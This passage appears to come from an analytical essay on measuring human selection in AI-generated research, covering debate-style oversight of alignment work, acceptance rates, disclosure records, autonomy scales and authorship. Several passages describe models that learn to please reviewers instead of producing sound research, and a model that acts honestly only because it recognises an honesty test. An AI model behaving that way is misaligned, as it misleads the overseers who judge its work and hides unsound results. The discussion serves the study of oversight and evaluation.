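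The help could be a debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right, or it could involve splitting a large question into smaller ones. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. He doesn't expect a crowd of untrained online workers to be able to evaluate new string theory, however much the task is divided. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Someone then has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't handle answers that depend on each other, as in the example of the ten papers.

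Reviewers can also learn about the process that produced the work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. If better training made 50 of the 100 arguments sound instead of five, 60% of those that passed would be sound, even if the reviewer passed 60% of the unsound ones. With the original generator and reviewer, only 32% were sound, so improving the generator can do more than protecting the reviewer's judgement.

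It is hard to know whether the generator has improved. Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still check, to predict how it will do on problems they can't. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm the prediction on the problems that matter without being able to evaluate them. They are right that the prediction can't be certain, but people often rely on such predictions, for instance when they trust a doctor who has treated easier cases well. The prediction is more doubtful for a model that has learned to please its reviewers, because it could succeed on checkable problems through a habit that fails on the others.

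Leike argues that researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They should be able to read and understand what such a model does, since alignment is their own field. If agents lack good judgement about what to study, he suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times.

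Replication would remove lucky results, which were a problem in both of Anthropic's studies, but not misinterpreted ones. If a model behaves honestly only because it recognises an honesty test, running the test 100 times will give the same misleading answer each time. A commenter on Leike's post points out that research requires judgement at every stage, including choosing what to plot and which patterns to mention, so there may be no single place for people to check it. Many of those choices are surely harmless, but a reviewer who sees only the finished report can't tell which ones aren't.

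Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than this exchange suggests. He is most worried about conceptual research, and accepts that a case for a model's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues propose much the same experiments on assisted review as he does. The optimistic case is strong for the experiments that go into a safety assessment, but considerably weaker for the final judgement about what they show together.

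### What a rising acceptance rate can mean

Suppose a company reports that its alignment researchers used to accept 14% of what its agents produced and now accept 61.5%. Human selection would have fallen from 2.8 bits per accepted output to 0.7, which looks like a big step towards automation.

A higher acceptance rate would reflect better research if the reviewers were still as good as the reviewer in the example before training. In that case, about 64% of the agents' work would have to be sound, as would 94% of the work that passed. But the agents could reach the same acceptance rate by learning to please the reviewers, and then only 7% of the work that passed would be sound. When Lean is the selector, a higher acceptance rate means that the agents write more valid proofs, but when a person selects without an independent standard, we can't tell from the rate alone whether the agents have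 become better at research or at persuasion.

If people still choose which results to believe, agents have automated the production of alignment research but not the research as a whole. People's choices may contribute less than one bit per result and still determine whether a company deploys a dangerous model. Carlsmith makes a related distinction between agents that do alignment research as well as the best human experts and a *hand-off*, after which people no longer help to ensure that the research is good or safe. Agents could match the best experts without people being ready for a hand-off.

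A company could complete the automation by letting a model choose what to believe, but this wouldn't make the choice more reliable. The company would first need evidence that the model judges at least as well as the people it replaces. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents and oversight methods on research that people completed after the agents' training cutoff, and on questions that are easy for experts but hard for everyone else. The answers in both cases are known, so someone would still have to decide how far to trust the test results when the answer isn't known, as with the safety of a model that nobody has deployed.

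## What must a report disclose for the selector's share to be estimated?

Readers outside a project can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether the agents were good or the reviewers lenient, and most papers don't report the rate. A short record would let readers estimate how much selection went into a result and how much of that selection people did. Most of the record's entries are on Tao's list of what announcements leave out. The main addition is a sample of the rejected outputs, because nobody can judge the selector without one.

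### A minimum record

The table shows what each entry lets a reader calculate. The last column gives the entries for an invented project in which two mathematicians publish one proof that a model wrote.

| Entry | What readers can calculate from it | Invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | Selection between problems | 10, which the mathematicians picked from a list of 40 |
| Runs per problem | Selection between attempts at one problem | 20 each, 200 in all |
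| Compute | Cost per result, including failures | $20 per run, $4,000 in all |
| Prompts and interventions | The effect of guidance, if someone repeats the runs without it | A standard prompt, plus a hint on one problem after 12 failed runs |
| Who or what chose at each stage | How the bits divide between people and programs | A model judge, then the mathematicians |
| Acceptance rate at each stage | The bits each selector added | The judge passed 40 of 200 drafts, and the mathematicians accepted 3 of the 40 |
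| Random sample of rejected outputs | Good outputs the selector missed, and whether another selector would do as well | 40 of the judge's 160 rejects, plus all 37 of the mathematicians' |

The three accepted proofs all solve the problem with the hint, and the mathematicians published the clearest of them.

### Estimating the human bits

Accepting three drafts out of 200 takes 6.06 bits of selection. The judge supplied 2.32 of these by passing one draft in five, and the mathematicians supplied the other 3.74 by accepting three of the 40 drafts they read.

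The figure of 3.74 bits assumes that any of the three proofs was good enough to publish. If only the clearest was, choosing it added at most another 1.58 bits, for a total of up to 5.3. The sample is also small. Three acceptances in 40 drafts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.6% to 20%, or 6.0 to 2.3 bits, and the real uncertainty is larger because drafts on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A fair estimate is that the mathematicians contributed about four bits by choosing among outputs, and probably between two and six.

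The mathematicians also picked ten problems from a list of 40, which adds two more bits. These bits belong on a separate line because the choice came before the model had written anything, and nobody knows how it would have done on the other 30.

Leaving out a single entry can greatly change the estimates. If the paper described only the problem it solved, readers would see three good proofs in 20 runs and calculate 2.7 bits of selection instead of 6.1. They would also see a cost of $400, a tenth of the true figure.

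The hint matters even though it isn't selection. The model failed in all 12 runs without it and succeeded in three of eight with it. The hint was worth 1.9 bits if the true success rate without it was 10%, and 8.6 bits if that rate was one in 1,000. Twelve runs are too few to distinguish between these rates, but because the record includes the prompts and the cost per run, another group could run the original prompt 100 more times for $2,000 to tell them apart.

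Suppose the mathematicians read the 40 drafts sampled from the judge's rejects and find one correct proof they would have accepted. This suggests that the judge rejected about four good proofs, in addition to the three it passed. The model's acceptance rate would then be about 3.5%, not the 1.5% that the published counts imply. One find in 40 is weak evidence, and the 160 rejects could contain anywhere from one to about 21 good proofs. Still, without the sample, a reader would have no reason to suspect that the judge had rejected any good proofs.

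Anyone can use the mathematicians' 37 rejected drafts to test whether a model could replace some of their selection. If a newer model narrows the same 40 drafts to ten, including the three good ones, a group repeating the project would need people for only the last 1.7 bits of selection, although the mathematicians themselves still did 3.7 bits.

### The case against percentages

In the invented project, people supplied 62% of the selection bits, and someone would likely report that people did 62% of the research. *From Formulation to Articulation*, by Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan, argues against such splits. A percentage means nothing until its author specifies what it measures, and hours worked, length of text, number of proof steps and originality can give different answers. A half-page lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. Contributions also depend on one another, as the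 selector and the expert's prompt did in the earlier example of a lemma.

This is a convincing argument against dividing credit, but it doesn't apply to counting attempts. The project made 200 runs and accepted three drafts. Readers who disagree about how much the hint mattered can still agree on these numbers and draw their own conclusions.

It isn't always clear, though, what counts as one attempt. According to Kakaes, in *Transformation*, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked on its September proof about the equations of fluid flow. One could call that one attempt or 10,000. To measure human selection, it makes sense to count each output that leaves the system and reaches the next selector, since people can choose only among what they see. The compute entry then covers the work inside the system. A single run that uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary ones probably involves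 a lot of internal selection.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

A Google DeepMind team proposed two ways of documenting AI mathematics alongside its agent Aletheia. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) grades each result on two scales. The first is a letter, with H if people produced the core mathematics, C if people and the AI both contributed something essential, and A if the AI produced the core without essential human intervention. The second rates significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). A paper on eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry, gets A2, meaning autonomous and publishable.

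The letters describe how an output came about, but not how many others people rejected, so a level A result can involve any number of bits of human selection. Feng and colleagues place their Erdős solutions at level A because people only corrected minor inaccuracies in them, but mathematicians had to go through 212 responses to find the 13 that answered the intended problem.

The team's other proposal, the *human-AI interaction card*, summarises who did what, and in what order. The six-line card for the eigenweights paper shows a person asking about three families of cases, one at a time, and Aletheia solving each. The card for a paper on independence polynomials shows a person posing a harder problem, Aletheia outlining a proof, and people working out the details. Each card links to the raw prompts and outputs.

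The cards are easy to read and much better than a one-sentence acknowledgment of a chatbot, but they cover only the path that led to the paper. For the independence polynomials, a footnote discloses that the researchers gave the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's output useful, but the card omits those models. Elsewhere in the paper, Feng and colleagues write that this result and the eigenweights came from a wider test on research problems, and that the AI made no progress on its own on most of them. They don't say how many problems there were. They suggest that other authors publish at least the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas, which would leave out the failures.

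Their results on the first round of First Proof show that a ten-row table is enough to fill this gap. They ran Aletheia twice on the ten problems, with a different base model each time, and published the verdict on every answer. Most experts judged six problems solved when the better run on each is counted, but the individual runs solved four and five. Both runs solved three of the six, so choosing between them added nothing there. Only one run solved each of the other three, so the choice was worth one bit per problem.

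Publishing prompts also lets researchers run them on a different generator. Gemini Deep Think failed on all three eigenweights prompts when the team ran it without Aletheia's system of checking and revising. It solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered, using about twice the compute.

Other autonomy scales have the same limitation. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) bases its five levels partly on who has the authority to accept a result, which is close to asking who the selector is. At its level L2, the AI does substantial research and people verify it. Research is at L2 whether those people approve every output or reject 99 in 100. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model, rates autonomy task by task because running experiments reached L4 on its scale while designing learning algorithms never got past L3. The two scales also use the same labels differently. L4 means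 full autonomy in *AutoResearch AI*, but in *ZGCM-1* people still set the objectives at L4.

### Five letters for information theory

Tian and Narayanan's classification has separate codes for how people and AI formulated the problem (F), solved it (S), checked the reasoning (A), certified any calculations (N) and wrote up the result (T). For example, S-0 means that a researcher prompted a model directly, S-1 means that the two worked through a long exchange, and S-2 means that the model ran inside an automated search. The codes are deliberately independent, because how a result was found or how well it was written up doesn't determine how carefully it was checked.

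This is a good way to record who or what checked a result. One paper bounds the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits, and its calculations have rigorous certificates. But its author has written that he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer the lowest level, A-0, for the reasoning. A single label such as "verified" would not have shown that the reasoning was less well checked than the calculations.

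When Tian and Narayanan applied the codes to 24 results, they left the S code blank for 11 because the papers disclosed too little about how people had used the models. Nine results had no A code. All 24 had the code F-0, which means people chose or formulated the question, but the code doesn't show how many other questions they had tried.

None of the codes covers the number of attempts either, so a researcher who sends a prompt once and one who sends it 100 times and keeps the best answer could both report S-0. Reporting the codes with the minimum record would work well, since the codes identify the selectors and the counts measure how much they selected.

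### Crediting only what standard tools cannot reproduce

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would judge a paper as a human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper, because nobody can reliably detect hidden AI use from the prose.

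This is the replacement test with standard AI tools as the replacement, but "can reproduce" must specify a number of attempts. If a tool finds a lemma once in 1,000 attempts, someone still has to recognise it among 999 failures. Subtracting the lemma would then also subtract ten bits of selection that may have required an expert. The baseline also changes whenever a company releases a better model, so the human contribution that remains in a paper from August could be smaller by December. An evaluation should therefore give its date, the tool and the number of attempts.

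Guo wants authors to disclose AI use by function, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, and normally to leave out product names, which he regards as advertising. Exact details of the system could go in a separate record. This would be fine if readers could see that record, since an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which generator was used. Guo also counts a clear account of failed routes modestly in a paper's favour, which is more credit than most schemes give it.

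### What mathematicians disclose now

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers the 152 new papers posted in two subject areas of the preprint server arXiv from 14 to 18 September. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read all of them.

| AI statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
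| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

De Bie thinks that the last figure probably underestimates actual use. That seems right, since authors who used AI can easily be among the 85 without a statement. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) put the share of new mathematics papers that disclose AI contributions at about half by late November. In De Bie's sample it was 40%, counting help with language. The samples differ, so the rise may not be as fast as it looks.

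Neither figure shows how often authors mention discarded attempts. De Bie had no category for them. He advises authors to name the models and say which sections or lemmas the models helped with and whether they explored, proved or reviewed, but he doesn't suggest giving the number of runs. Tian and Narayanan mention "multiple prompts" and "extended discussions" when describing their cases, but never give a count of failures. The three notes by computer scientists quoted at the start gave no counts either. Such disclosures are probably rare, though someone would have to go through De Bie's published list of statements to measure how rare.

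De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors and had received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement, and some refused to name the model they had used.

Requiring authors to disclose AI use does not guarantee useful disclosures. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that had such a requirement. The rule was vague and rarely enforced, and even among well-meaning authors, only a few gave enough detail to be useful. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished first pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance.

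Another submission came from authors who admitted they had never read it. They were testing whether an AI-written paper could get past human referees, and planned to train their model on the referees' comments. They left the referees to judge the proof, and the referees did not know their comments would be used for training. If the paper had been accepted, a record of who chose at each stage would have had to list the referees as the first people to read the paper.

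### Whose name goes on the paper?

The paper on the unit-distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as its author. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck objected after a blogger named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. He said that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people "at the end of the funnel".

Those people are the selectors, or at least the last of them. Bubeck has a point, since a model that needs little selection owes its success mostly to the people who built it. But naming the company instead of the selectors makes it harder to find out who rejected what.

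Most publishers don't allow an AI system as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the Association for Computing Machinery's rule that every author must be "an identifiable human being". According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, a basic value of mathematics is that specific authors take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. The Next Web reports that the declaration asks mathematicians to disclose all use of AI tools and to refuse authorship to AI systems. AI companies have not settled on this practice. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

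People wrote the final versions of Aletheia's papers, also for accountability, even where the AI had done enough that a human in its place would have been a co-author. So the author list shows who is responsible for a paper, but readers can't infer from it who had the ideas or did the choosing. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, suggests recording these roles separately. One person may choose the problem, guide the model and select the final argument, while another spends days finding and repairing a gap. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, go further and want the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication lists. If it did, authors would have less reason to hide how much a model did or how often it failed.

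### Costs and incentives

A complete log of 10,000 agents would be expensive to store and impossible for a person to read. Tian and Narayanan expect detailed research records in general to become too long for people to read, and propose publishing a machine-readable record alongside an explanation for humans. Someone must then check that the two agree. The minimum record is much easier to keep, since most of it is a handful of numbers that software could count.

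The sample of rejected outputs is the exception, because checking 40 rejected drafts at an hour each would take the invented project's mathematicians as long as their original selection did. They could instead publish the sample without reading it and leave the checking to anyone who doubts the judge. Depositing all 200 drafts and letting the journal draw the sample would be better still, because authors might otherwise choose rejects that make the selector look good.

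Authors may also have good reasons to keep some prompts private, for example if the prompts contain ideas for an unfinished paper, but they could still publish the counts.

Incentives are a harder problem than cost. A company that solves one problem in ten gets a better headline by announcing only that one, and *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) raises the concern that firms will favour questions that show off their models. Feng and colleagues describe a "somewhat perverse incentive" for mathematicians, too, to overstate what AI contributed to their work, because this attracts publicity. Guo's scheme would give them the opposite incentive, since anything AI could have done would count for nothing. Readers will therefore find it hard to correct for bias in these statements, because they don't know whether a given author was tempted to overstate or understate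 AI's contribution.

Trombetti gives researchers a selfish reason to report failures. Several groups may each spend heavily on the same problem and rediscover the same argument or dead end. A public collection of attempts would let them check first what others had tried. It would also show how many other groups had tried the problem and given up, which no single paper can. To be useful, each entry would need to state the model and the budget, because a failure with a weak model is little reason not to try a stronger one.

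Journals are best placed to change the incentives because they can require the record for publication. De Bie reports that Springer will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. SODA's experience suggests that authors will answer an open question vaguely, so a form with separate boxes for the number of problems and the number of runs would probably work better. A dishonest author could still write "1" in both boxes, but the model's provider usually has logs of how often the author ran it, and a journal that suspected a false count could ask to see them.
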